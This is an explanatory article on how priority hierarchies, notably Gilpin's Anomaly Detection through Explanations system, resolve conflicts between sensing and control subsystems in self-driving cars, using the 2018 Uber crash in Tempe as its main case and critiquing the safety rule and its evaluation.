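# Priority hierarchies for conflicting subsystems in self-driving cars, and whether they can be learned from human feedback

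## What happens when parts of a self-driving car disagree?

The software that steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving car draws on many subsystems, each with its own task and output, such as a camera system that labels objects, a laser scanner that measures distances, and a module that works the brakes. Sometimes their outputs contradict each other, but the car still has to act, often within a second or two.

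In the MIT doctoral thesis *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, Leilani Gilpin (2020) proposed settling disagreements between subsystems with a priority hierarchy, a ranked list of goals in which the car satisfies a higher goal before it considers a lower one. Passenger safety is at the top. A program then trusts or discounts each subsystem according to what its report means for those goals. Gilpin wrote the list by hand. Other researchers use people's feedback to estimate what they want, and similar methods might one day produce or correct such a list.

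### From sensors to brakes

Most self-driving cars rely on cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras capture colour, shape and texture (*A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI*, 2025), so they are well suited to reading traffic signs and recognising pedestrians. Their images deteriorate at night, in fog or rain and, according to *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), in glare from direct sunlight. Lidar (light detection and ranging) measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, precisely enough to map an object's three-dimensional shape. Radar does much the same with radio waves. It also measures velocity directly, from the change in frequency of echoes off moving objects, but its resolution is too low to show outlines well.

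Cameras, lidar and radar perform very differently in bad weather. According to *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), rain and fog scatter and weaken lidar's pulses, while radar still works well. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates both cameras and lidar "poor" in such conditions and radar "very good".

Engineers therefore combine the sensors' data, which they call sensor fusion. The robotaxi company Waymo (2021) describes it as a way to raise confidence in what the sensors detect. Its newest system, which Waymo (2026) announced for driverless service, still uses all three types of sensor, with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars by Electrek's count.

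Four stages follow sensing. Perception detects, tracks and labels objects. Prediction estimates where each one will go. Planning chooses a trajectory, which is the car's path and speed over the next stretch of time, and control turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. Each stage works from the output of the one before, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong prediction and then a bad plan, even if no component is broken.

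### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Fortune (2018) named her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. She was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself along a mapped test route, with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

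The fullest account is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators used the car's own data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. In the table below, "Other" was the software's label for an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label and sensor | Predicted path |
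|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating (lidar) | Alternating between the two above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the lane to the car's left |
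| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system reported no sensor failure. Radar detected Herzberg at a distance of about 350 feet, and the system tracked something in that position until the end. The problem was that the software discarded the object's earlier positions each time it changed the object's label. Without them, it couldn't tell which way the object was moving, so it usually predicted that the object would stay still. When a label lasted for a moment, the software predicted that the object would travel along its lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Neither prediction put the object in the car's path until the last second and a half.

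Even if the system had correctly labelled the pedestrian, it might not have predicted the crossing. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from observed movement, and only if it had continuously labelled the object a pedestrian.

The car had room to stop. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, and could increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, stopping from 44.8 mph takes about 42 metres. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 74 metres from the point of collision. The last chance to stop in time passed a little over two seconds before the collision, while the software was predicting a bicycle in the next lane. In *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving*, a talk from soon after the crash, Gilpin estimated from the few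 facts then public that the car could at best have swerved, but the recorded data contradict that estimate.

With 1.5 seconds left, the planner produced a trajectory to the right of the supposedly stationary object. Three tenths of a second later, that trajectory was no longer possible, and avoiding the collision required harder braking than the limits allowed. The software then held back braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression", while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to step in. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, Uber did this because it feared that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

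The hazard remained after the one second had passed. The design still allowed maximum braking only if it would prevent the collision entirely. Since it would not, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph.

Many retellings, Gilpin's thesis among them, rest on the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, and the final report corrects it in several places:

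- **First detection.** The early figures were about six seconds and 43 mph, for radar and lidar together. The final ones are 5.6 seconds and 44.3 mph for radar, with lidar 0.4 seconds behind.
- **Labels.** The early account ran from unknown object to vehicle to bicycle. The full sequence began with "vehicle" and switched back and forth many times.
- **Emergency braking.** The early account repeated Uber's statement that it disabled emergency braking under computer control to reduce erratic behaviour. The final report describes the narrower arrangement above: a one-second delay, then hard braking only where it could prevent the crash. It also moves the moment when the system recognised the emergency from 1.3 to 1.2 seconds before impact.
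- **Warning.** According to the early account, the design included no alert to the operator. There was one, 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late to use.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the main cause. Phone records showed that the operator's phone was streaming a television programme. The agency also faulted Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its lack of safeguards against their growing complacency. It listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's thin oversight of testing as further factors.

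That list does not include disagreement between subsystems. Gilpin traces the death to "an unresolved disagreement among parts", in which the vision system's label oscillated while lidar detected a moving object. The final report confirms that the labels oscillated, but the investigators attribute them to lidar, so most of the conflict was between successive outputs of one subsystem.

### Three kinds of conflict

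The simplest conflict is between two sensors at one moment. In fog, radar may return a strong echo from a stopped lorry while the camera image shows an empty road. In a milder case from the Tempe data, radar estimated the object's speed, and 0.4 seconds later lidar detected an object of unknown velocity, which the software treated as stationary. Physics often provides good reasons to prefer one sensor, such as radar in fog or a camera for the colour of a traffic light.

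A subsystem can also contradict itself over time. If its label for an object switches between "vehicle" and "unknown" several times in about a second, the label is unreliable, because real objects don't change that way. The car can detect this without a second sensor by comparing each report with the one before. The rest of the report can still be useful. Lidar's labels for Herzberg kept changing, but each came with a detection of something solid in roughly the right place, which a driver would have wanted to know whatever it was.

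In the remaining kind of disagreement, a planned action conflicts with sensor data. The planned swerve to the right made sense for a stationary object, but the prediction behind it was contradicted when lidar placed a bicycle fully in the car's path. The car needed a new plan or a safe fallback action, which choosing a better sensor would not have provided.

Commands can also conflict, and this was one reason the car in the Tempe crash was driving without the automatic emergency braking that Volvo builds into the XC90. Uber switched that braking off whenever its self-driving system was running, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brake module could not rank a Volvo command against an Uber one. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact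 speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority in different circumstances.

### What to aim for and what to believe

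An order of goals ranks what the car should achieve, such as safety before comfort, while an order of trust ranks which subsystem to believe when reports conflict. Uber's design contained a version of each. For trust, its perception software favoured tracking by some sensors over others and gave more weight to recent observations. For goals, its braking rules put avoiding needless violent manoeuvres ahead of softening a crash the car could no longer prevent.

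The Tempe crash shows why the two need separate answers. Making "never hit a person" Uber's top goal would have changed nothing between 5.2 and 2.5 seconds before impact, because the software predicted nobody in the car's path. It was wrong about what was on the road, and fixing that meant changing how it weighed and remembered its sensors' reports. At 0.2 seconds before impact, the system placed a bicycle directly in the car's path and was considering no other interpretation, so a perfect order of trust would not have helped. The remaining question was whether to brake as hard as possible when the car would hit someone anyway. Uber had chosen not to, and it reversed that decision after the crash.

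The one-second delay in between involved both. Whether to wait depends on how likely the alarm is to be false and how bad a needless emergency stop is compared with a miss (a real danger that goes unreported or, here, unanswered).

Gilpin proposes combining the two orders by using goals to decide, in each case, which report to trust. A report of a large object moving near the car bears directly on passenger safety, so it outweighs a muddled label for the same object. Gilpin had already raised this idea in the talk, describing the doctoral project as finding the most important part of inconsistent information, since "not all contradictions are equal".

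A report of an obstacle can be false, however much the obstacle would matter if it were real. A car that always acted on its most alarming report would keep braking for nothing, which is the behaviour that Uber's delay was meant to prevent. Deriving trust from goals is a sensible policy where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, but it doesn't establish what is on the road.

Ranking the goals also doesn't settle whether a lower goal can ever outweigh a higher one. Under a strict, or lexicographic, order, it can't. If limiting injury ranks above comfort, no gain in comfort justifies even a slightly worse impact. A weighted sum multiplies the score on each goal by a number and adds up the results, so a large enough gain in comfort or speed can offset a small loss of safety.

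Either kind of ranking could come from an engineer or from other people's judgements. Preference learning uses people's feedback to estimate what they want, and the feedback takes several forms. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two trajectories and picks the better one. In a rating, a person scores a single trajectory. In a correction, a person changes what the car is doing, for example by taking the wheel or braking. A demonstration is a stretch of driving for the software to learn from. All of these show most directly how people want a car to drive. A passenger needs no technical knowledge to tell that a stop was too harsh, but nobody can judge whether the lidar was right without knowing what was actually on the road.

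## How does a priority hierarchy decide which subsystem to trust?

Gilpin's system, Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE), is a layer of software that checks the subsystems driving a car. For each subsystem, a program first turns the raw output into a qualitative description, a few plain facts such as "large object, moving". A reasonableness monitor then checks those facts against commonsense rules and gives a verdict with reasons. Finally, the explanation synthesizer compares the reasons from all the monitors and uses the priority hierarchy to decide which subsystem to trust and which to discount.

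The model car has only three subsystems: vision, lidar and "tactics", which covers the brakes, steering and engine power. Gilpin writes in *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, a short conference version of the work, that these are the fewest that can represent the conflict in the Tempe crash.

Gilpin intends these explanations for the car itself, whereas most explainable-AI tools produce explanations for people to read after the event. A program can compare two short statements about the same object, but it can't directly compare a camera system's label with a lidar unit's table of distances.

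### A committee and its supervisor

The design comes from human organisations. As Gilpin describes them, good organisations give each task to a committee, whose members watch each other's work and can correct or expel anyone who does it badly. This is less efficient than having people work alone, but it limits the damage one bad member can do. A supervisor sets the committee's goals and checks its performance. If the supervisor is the problem, the members can complain to a higher committee.

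In ADE, the monitored subsystems are the committees, the synthesizer is their supervisor, and the priority hierarchy is the supervisor's list of goals. If the synthesizer makes bad decisions, an engineer has to remove, reorder, or add priorities by hand, since ADE cannot revise its own priorities. The subsystems and their monitors can stay as they are.

The approach also draws on older work by the MIT researcher Marvin Minsky, who argued in *The Society of Mind* that a mind could consist of many small parts, each mindless by itself. Gilpin compares a modern car to such a mind because its anti-lock brakes, power steering and obstacle detection each do one job and have no common language. Minsky also held that no single problem-solving method always works, so a mind needs some parts that specialise in recognising and suppressing mistakes. The reasonableness monitors apply that idea to a car.

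### From raw output to a verdict

Vision needs almost no translation, because its output is already a list of labels. Lidar needs the most. The simulated lidar unit in Gilpin's early experiments sends out 11 pulses at every second degree of a full turn, which gives 1,980 readings every tenth of a second. A program searches them for the edges of objects. If the distances to an object's two edges are $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the angle between them is $\theta$, the law of cosines gives its width $x$:

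$$x^2 = d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2d_1d_2\cos\theta$$

A car two metres wide with its edges four metres away spans about 29 degrees of the field of view. An unbroken run of hits spanning that angle at that distance is therefore probably a vehicle, and is certainly too wide to be a person on foot. Comparing successive snapshots shows whether the object is moving.

This method needs no training examples. Gilpin describes a car that has never encountered a pedestrian walking a bicycle. The car might be unable to label what it detects, but it could still register a moving object about two metres wide.

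For tactics, a program reads the log of messages between the car's mechanical parts and converts the numbers into terms such as "increasing", "decreasing" and "no change". It uses these terms to build a summary of the last few seconds, for example that the car has been moving quickly in a straight line.

Each description then goes to its monitor. The monitor first uses forward chaining, applying rules to the facts it has to derive more facts. It then looks for a rule that concludes "reasonable". For example, under one vision rule, a report of a moving object is reasonable if the object is an animal. If no rule leads to that conclusion, the monitor labels the report "unreasonable".

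Some of the everyday knowledge comes from ConceptNet, a free database that links words by relations such as "is a". In Gilpin's standard example, a vision system reports a mailbox crossing the street. The monitor classifies "cross" as a kind of movement that requires an actor that can move itself. ConceptNet links "mailbox" to "object" rather than to "person", "animal" or "vehicle", so the report fails. If the description adds "in a hurricane", the monitor treats the mailbox as pushed by an outside force, and the report passes.

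Other monitors have their own rules. The rules for tactics concern safe driving. For example, a car at high speed should not stop suddenly. For an earlier monitor of driving plans, Gilpin used a script to extract 221 candidate rules from the Massachusetts driver's manual and kept 90 of them.

The verdict is a yes or no on whether a report is plausible. A camera system's report of a pedestrian crossing an empty road could pass, because pedestrians do cross roads.

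### Four priorities, one in use

Two plausible reports can call for different actions, so the synthesizer also needs a way to tell which matters more. Gilpin starts by distinguishing an error, which is an incorrect internal state, from a failure, which has consequences. A driver who rolls through a stop sign with nobody around has broken a rule, but Gilpin would not call that a failure.

By the same reasoning, a car can disregard a drifting plastic bag but should stop for a large object in the road, even one it can't identify. Gilpin writes that most self-driving cars had trouble making this distinction and kept stopping and starting. Many manufacturers responded by making the software ignore objects detected with low confidence. ADE instead bases the decision on what the object could do to the people in the car.

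Its priorities are, in order:

1. Passenger safety
2. Passenger perceived safety
3. Passenger comfort
4. Efficiency, such as an efficient route

Gilpin calls these "specifically vague", and kept them so to avoid some of the ethical questions about particular obstacles.

The working program implements only the first priority, passenger safety. The aim was to detect failures that could cause harm, and Gilpin considered that priority sufficient. Perceived safety exists only as a sketch with two conditions: the car changes speed and direction cautiously, and there are no "ominous" objects, such as something whose shadow makes it look bigger than it is. The sketch assumes the car has already met the first priority, which makes the hierarchy a strict order.

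With only one priority in use, though, the program never had to sacrifice comfort or efficiency for safety. Gilpin's experiments tested the rule for passenger safety but not the order of the four goals.

### The rule for passenger safety

A passenger is safe if the car keeps the same speed and direction and avoids threatening objects. A threatening object is one that is large, moving and near the car.

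Gilpin also writes both statements in first-order logic, a formal language for claims about objects and their properties. Let $s$ and $t$ be two successive states of the car, $x$ an object and $v$ a description of the car's velocity. In slightly shortened notation, the definition of a threat is:

$$\text{threat}(x,s) \iff \text{moving}(x,s) \land \text{near}(x,s) \land \text{large}(x,s)$$

The symbol $\land$ means "and". The safety rule uses that definition:

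$$\text{car}(v,s) \land \text{next}(s,t) \land \text{car}(v,t) \land \neg\exists x\,[\text{threat}(x,s) \lor \text{threat}(x,t)] \Rightarrow \text{safe}(s,t)$$

Here $\text{car}(v,s)$ means that the car has velocity $v$ in state $s$, and $\text{next}(s,t)$ means that $t$ comes directly after $s$. The part beginning $\neg\exists x$ means that no object is a threat in either state. Since $v$ is a description like "fast and forward" rather than a number, a change from 43 to 44 mph doesn't necessarily break the rule.

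The double arrow makes the first formula a definition, so anything that is moving, near and large is a threat, and nothing else is. The single arrow in the second formula means that the passenger is safe if the conditions hold, but not necessarily in danger if they don't. For example, a car that slows gently for a red light may fail the first condition without endangering its passenger. The synthesizer nevertheless treats an unmet condition as a violation of the goal.

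### Turning the rule into a checklist

The synthesizer applies the rule by backward chaining, which produces a goal tree. It starts from the conclusion to be established, finds a rule that yields that conclusion, and replaces the conclusion with the rule's conditions. It does the same with each condition until it reaches statements it can check directly against the monitors' facts.

"The passenger is safe" first splits into steady driving and the absence of threats. Steady driving then splits into three facts about the car. To establish that there are no threats, the synthesizer must check every object in both states. Since a threat has to be moving, near and large, an object is harmless under the rule if any one of those is false. The "and" in the definition of a threat therefore becomes an "or" in the tree:

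- The passenger is safe between $s$ and $t$ if both of these hold:
  - The car drives steadily:
    - it has velocity $v$ in state $s$, and
    - $t$ comes directly after $s$, and
    - it has velocity $v$ in state $t$.
  - No object is a threat. For each object:
    - in state $s$, it is not moving, or not near, or not large, and
    - in state $t$, it is not moving, or not near, or not large.

The tree in Gilpin's conference paper has more branches because it keeps each intermediate statement next to the conditions that would prove it. The synthesizer can then use "safe driving" directly if it already has that fact, or derive it from the three facts about the car.

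A plastic bag blowing past the windscreen satisfies the tree because it is not large, a lorry far down the road because it is not near, and a car parked at the kerb because it is not moving. An object violates the tree only if it is large, near and moving all at once in at least one of the two states.

### The simulated Tempe case

Uber had not released its crash data, so Gilpin and colleagues recreated the crash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, then ran ADE on the simulation logs. According to the conference paper, they set the scene about six seconds before impact and ran the simulation three times to check that the results were consistent.

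CARLA could not simulate a pedestrian walking with a bicycle, so Gilpin altered the lidar data by hand to reflect the bicycle's length. Gilpin also wrote the vision output directly, as labels that switched among "vehicle", "bike" and "unknown object". In the real car, the changing labels came mostly from lidar. The case therefore shows how ADE reasons once it has these reports, but not whether real sensors would supply them.

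The monitors passed their reasons to the synthesizer as triples, each with a subject, a relation and a value. The descriptions in the table below follow the slides from Gilpin's thesis defence, and `input_data[4]` is the pedestrian with the bicycle.

| Subsystem | Description | Verdict | Two of the triples | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Vehicle, bike, unknown object | Unreasonable | `(all_labels, inconsistent, negRel)` and `(all_labels, locatedAt, consistent)` | Discount |
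| Lidar | Moving object, 5 feet tall, top left | Reasonable | `(input_data[4], hasSize, large)` and `(input_data[4], moving, True)` | Avoid |
| Tactics | Moving quickly, going straight | Reasonable | `(input_data, direction, forward)` and `(input_data, speed, fast)` | Proceed |

Vision failed because the only link the monitor found in its commonsense data between the three labels was that a vehicle, a bike and an unknown object can all be in the same place. Lidar passed partly because a moving object of that size is something to avoid. Tactics passed because the car had been travelling fast and straight for the previous ten seconds, which is normal driving.

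The synthesizer then worked through the goal tree. The car's speed and direction were steady, which satisfied that half of the tree. Lidar had also detected some smaller objects, which did not count as threats. For `input_data[4]`, the tree required that the object be not moving, not near or not large, but it was moving, near and large.

When that condition failed, the threat rule applied, and the synthesizer added `(input_data[4], IsA, threat)`, a fact that no subsystem had reported. Gilpin calls this a "strong" reason, and the synthesizer uses it to justify trusting lidar and discounting vision.

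The rule requires the object to be near, but the triples that Gilpin prints in the published example cover only its motion and size. They are a selection, so the program may also have had the object's distance. The distance matters because the real car was still some 350 feet from Herzberg about six seconds before impact.

The final output was advice to "veer and slow down", with the explanation that the car was going too fast to stop suddenly, vision was inconsistent, and lidar data strongly supported avoiding the object crossing the street.

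The goal tree can't have produced all of this advice, since it lists conditions for safety, not manoeuvres. The remark about stopping matches the tactics rule against sudden stops at high speed, but Gilpin doesn't explain how that rule leads to veering, which would itself break the condition of steady direction. The car also didn't need to stop suddenly, because braking at about a quarter of Uber's limit would have been enough from that distance.

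### Why lidar won

The synthesizer trusted lidar, but its rule for passenger safety refers only to motion, distance, size and the car's own velocity, not to any sensor. If the camera system had steadily reported a large pedestrian-shaped object moving close to the car while the lidar description kept changing, the same tree would have favoured vision. If lidar had reported a plastic bag, the tree would still have applied, and that report would have given the synthesizer no reason to change course.

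A fixed order of trust, such as "believe lidar over cameras", would have given the same answer in this case, but it would also have given that answer in heavy rain, when lidar is unreliable. Gilpin suggests that data from a weather sensor could strengthen or weaken the lidar monitor's explanation, though the three-subsystem model has no such sensor.

The priority hierarchy resolved only part of the conflict. Vision's monitor had already marked its labels as unreasonable and recommended discounting them before the synthesizer considered safety. Lidar and tactics were both judged reasonable, but lidar recommended avoiding the object and tactics recommended proceeding. The commonsense checks could not settle this disagreement, so the synthesizer relied on the safety goal, which made going straight on acceptable only if there was no threat ahead. The goal's most distinctive contribution was to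 let lidar's warning override a normal driving plan.

Gilpin's general description of the synthesizer is harder to reconcile with this example. In one passage, Gilpin writes that if a priority is violated, the subsystem in question should be examined and its output discounted. Read literally, that could count against lidar, whose report broke the safety goal. But in the example, the synthesizer trusted lidar's report of the danger. The two are consistent only if "violating a priority" means behaving unsafely, as the car would by driving on, and not reporting that something is unsafe.

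### Discounting is not ignoring

Gilpin describes the vision system as "confused" rather than "corrupted". It reported both that something was there and what it was. The labels contradicted each other, but they all referred to the same place, as the triple `(all_labels, locatedAt, consistent)` records. The synthesizer could therefore disregard the labels and keep the detection as evidence.

Once vision's labels are set aside, vision supports lidar, because both locate an object near the car. Ignoring vision altogether would have lost that support. Uber's software lost evidence in a similar way when it discarded an object's earlier positions along with its old label.

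ADE doesn't quantify how much to discount a report. A monitor's verdict is either "reasonable" or "unreasonable", and its recommendation is simply to "discount". Gilpin thinks reasonableness should eventually be a score, which would let the synthesizer distinguish a slightly odd report from an absurd one.

The program's explanations don't always make this distinction. In one test, Gilpin changed a pedestrian's label to "traffic cone". The monitor correctly flagged the object as too tall for a cone, but its explanation ended with "ignoring objects detected to the right", where the pedestrian was. A similar example in Gilpin's defence slides uses "discounting" instead. The choice of word could matter a great deal for a car about to turn right, because the pedestrian was there even though the label was wrong.

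### Changing the evidence, and breaking ties

The synthesizer stores its reasons in an argument tree, which contains everything it needs to test for each priority. An engineer or investigator can add or withdraw a fact and see whether the conclusion changes. In the Tempe case, withdrawing the fact that `input_data[4]` is large would satisfy the "not large" alternative, and the threat would disappear. Gilpin suggests that these counterfactual questions could help in legal proceedings after an accident.

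A priority hierarchy matters only when subsystems report on the same thing and disagree. If one report concerns an object on the left and another concerns tyre pressure, the synthesizer can only list them. It also just summarizes reports that overlap but agree.

The choice is harder when several courses of action are reasonable and each has a convincing explanation. Gilpin proposes that the car could then simulate what would happen if it accepted each set of reports. If accepting one set would lead to a dangerous outcome, such as hitting an object of unknown mass, the car would have less reason to believe it. This extends the principle behind the safety rule, since the car would judge reports by the consequences of acting on them. Gilpin left the idea for future work.

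The basic design has stayed the same since. *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal, 2021) again combines a synthesizer with a priority hierarchy. *Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023) describes work to extend the approach to other kinds of robot and to combine its explicit rules with neural networks. It also raises a problem one would expect from the committee model, that there is no way to correct a machine's bad explanation, whereas people can correct or retract theirs. Gilpin proposes representing explanations as layers of information, with room for further layers that record people's annotations or the system's confidence.

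## How well does the hand-written hierarchy work, and where does it fail?

The simulated Tempe crash was a single case, so it couldn't show how often ADE gets the answer right. To measure that, Gilpin needed many errors, but public self-driving data sets contain almost none because their makers curate the labels by hand. Gilpin therefore added errors to nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. In a poster summarising the thesis, Gilpin calls the result the first data set of "multi-modal errors", meaning errors that involve more than one subsystem.

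### Errors added to clean data

Each object in nuScenes has a label and a box that gives its size and position. In every frame (a single moment of a drive), Gilpin's program picked half the objects at random and altered them. It gave some a different label, while keeping each label about as common as before. It changed the size of others by adding a random amount, up to two standard deviations. Gilpin stayed within that range because bigger errors, such as a car more than 20 metres wide, are too easy to catch.

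Gilpin tested ADE in three configurations on the 18,538 labelled objects in a small version of nuScenes, and averaged the results of ten randomised runs. With no synthesizer, ADE reported every error that any monitor found. In the single-subsystem configuration, it always followed one arbitrarily chosen subsystem. In the safety configuration, the synthesizer applied the passenger-safety priority.

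A miss is an altered object that ADE failed to report, and a false alarm is an unaltered object that it reported as wrong. The first three columns of figures are Gilpin's, as shares of all objects. The last two are calculated from them as shares of the unaltered and altered objects, assuming exactly half were altered.

| Configuration | Correct | False alarms | Misses | Unaltered objects flagged | Altered objects missed |
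|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% | 14.2% | 14.6% |
| Single subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 6.4% |
| Safety | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 9.6% | 3.4% |

The safety configuration made fewer than half as many mistakes as ADE without a synthesizer, about 1,200 per run instead of 2,700. Always siding with one subsystem reduced misses but slightly increased false alarms, as expected from a detector that simply flags more objects. The safety configuration reduced both, so it must have been more discriminating.

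Gilpin doesn't break down the results by type of object or error, so it is hard to tell what that was. The only explanation given is that "threatening" objects got a higher priority to be classified as erroneous. In the Tempe example, by contrast, the threat was a reason to trust lidar. Paying special attention to errors about dangerous objects makes sense, but ADE normally discounts a report it classifies as wrong, and discounting a correct report of a nearby lorry could be disastrous. The size errors may also have favoured this configuration, because they only made objects bigger, and large objects are more likely to count as threats.

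The false-alarm rate would matter more on the road than in the test, where half of all objects were wrong. Suppose that only one report in 100 is wrong and that the rates in the table still apply. Out of 10,000 reports, ADE would catch about 97 of the 100 errors but also flag about 950 of the 9,900 correct reports, or roughly ten false alarms for every real error. That ratio might be acceptable to an engineer reviewing logs, but it would be too high for a car that discounted every flagged report.

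### What the score leaves out

The test measured whether ADE could spot inserted errors. No car drove or braked in response, and missing an error about a distant parked van counted the same as missing one about a pedestrian ahead.

The errors were also of a kind that the monitors are well suited to catch. In one example, Gilpin changed a car's label to "adult pedestrian", and the monitor flagged the pedestrian as too wide and too deep. A table of typical sizes for each label could catch many such errors without any reasoning about safety. In real driving, by contrast, fog can degrade a camera's view of everything at once, and a perception program can repeat the same mistake on every frame.

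Gilpin tried to find real errors in perception programs that had competed in the public nuScenes challenges, but most of the programs were not open source, and the rest would have needed substantial changes to run on nuScenes. The challenges' test data were also private.

Every inserted error also lasted for a single frame. Errors that last several frames require careful object tracking, which Gilpin considered outside the scope of the thesis. Uber's software changed its classification of Herzberg over several seconds, so the test omits the type of inconsistency that inspired ADE.

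Gilpin compared ADE only with simpler versions of itself. Gilpin did not run statistical sensor fusion, which combines reports according to their likely reliability, on the same errors. The results suggest that the safety priority improves ADE, but they can't show whether ADE is better than the methods engineers already use.

### Hard cases for the safety rule

The safety rule defines a threat as any object that is moving, near and large. Even a perfect score would not have shown that this definition is correct. We can check it without data by considering a few objects it might misclassify.

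| Object close to the car | Moving | Large | Threat under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine stopped in the car's lane | No | Yes | No |
| Small child running into the road | Yes | No | No |
| Plastic bag drifting across the road | Yes | No | No |
| Loose tarpaulin blowing across the road | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the verdict on the plastic bag is right.

The fire engine is standing still, so it does not count as a threat. If the car drives towards it at a steady speed, both halves of the rule are satisfied and the passenger counts as "safe" right up to the collision. Gilpin did not intend this. Elsewhere, the thesis describes large objects in general as threats, "especially ones that are moving", but under the formula only moving objects count.

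Deleting the requirement would make the rule treat every parked car and roadside wall as a threat. A better test is whether the car and the object will be in the same place at the same time. A stationary fire engine 60 metres ahead of a car doing 45 mph would then count as a threat, because the car would reach it in three seconds. But this test depends on predicted paths, and Uber's predictions were wrong until the last second and a half.

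The child and the plastic bag have identical entries in the table, so no rule that uses only motion, distance and size can distinguish them. A threshold for "large" low enough to include the child would also include many bags. A bag is harmless because it is light and soft, and the tarpaulin is a false alarm for the same reason. Gilpin also mentions nails and potholes, which can burst a tyre and cause an accident, though neither is large or moving. The rule therefore needs some estimate of what an object would do to the car, perhaps based on its material or the way it moves.

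The rule's verdict on the child is arguably correct if the goal is to protect only the people in the car, because a small child poses little physical danger to them. To protect the child too, the rule should treat anything that might be a person as a threat, whatever its size. This fix relies on labels, which ADE discounts when they keep changing. To help in a case like Tempe, the rule would have to keep "person" as a possibility until the evidence ruled it out.

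The hierarchy can also fail when the car is missing information. Gilpin describes a truck that blocks the view of a crosswalk. A human driver can imagine somebody stepping out from behind it, but the safety rule considers only objects the car has detected. To handle this case, the car would have to treat the hidden area as a place where a person might be, and slow down.

An object can also be visible while its speed is unknown. In the conference paper, Gilpin writes the rule in Prolog, a programming language that normally treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it. An object of unknown speed would therefore not count as moving, so it would not count as a threat. Uber's software made the same mistake when lidar first detected Herzberg. The goal tree in the thesis, read strictly, has the opposite effect, because the program must establish that an object is *not* moving before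 dismissing it. The rule should record "unknown" separately and specify how the car responds.

The other half of the rule, which requires steady driving, fails when the car needs to brake or swerve. If a large object is moving across the road just ahead, driving on violates the condition on threats. Braking hard changes the car's speed from "fast" to "slow", and swerving changes its direction, so both violate the condition on steady driving. The car's speed is steady again once it has stopped, but it has to break the rule to stop. Because every response is a violation, the rule can be used to detect the emergency but not to choose a response.

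Gilpin's informal description of the goal tree is more lenient. It prohibits only large or sudden changes, so it would allow gentle braking but still not an emergency stop. One fix is to move steady driving down the hierarchy, to perceived safety or comfort. Under a strict order, the car could then brake as hard as necessary to avoid a threat. But part of the steady-driving condition belongs at the top, because an abrupt stop can cause a crash with the car behind. The safety rule would need to compare the danger that remains after each possible action, instead of passing or failing each one.

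### When both reports are reasonable

Fixing the rule still wouldn't settle a disagreement between two believable reports. Suppose the camera system reports a lawnmower (Gilpin's example of an unusual object) in the road and lidar finds nothing there. Either there really is a lawnmower, or the car's perception is faulty.

Gilpin proposes breaking ties by simulating what would follow from accepting each report and aiming for the "least bad" consequences. The car can't simulate everything that might happen, so it would consider only possibilities that some evidence supports. For example, it wouldn't plan for a meteor strike unless something suggested that a meteor was coming.

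For the lawnmower, the possible outcomes are:

| Belief and action | Lawnmower is there | Road is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the camera system and brake | Car stops in time | Needless stop |
| Believe lidar and drive on | Collision | No harm |

The collision appears only in the simulation where the car relies on lidar and lidar is wrong. If the car simulated each report only in the world where that report was true, it would find no danger in either. Gilpin writes that simulation matters most when the car has accepted premises that don't fit the real situation. The drawback is that two competing reports require four simulations, and ten would require a hundred.

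It also isn't clear what "least bad" means. If the car compares only the worst outcome of each choice, it will brake for every lawnmower its camera system ever imagines. If it compares average outcomes, it needs a probability. Let $p$ be the chance that the lawnmower is there, $H$ the harm of hitting it and $B$ the harm of braking. Braking is the better choice when

$$pH > B, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{B}{H}$$

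If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the chance of a lawnmower exceeds 0.1%. ADE doesn't estimate this probability, because its monitors only label reports reasonable or unreasonable. Gilpin built it partly as an alternative to "uninterpretable confidence scores", but simulation would need some kind of confidence score to work well.

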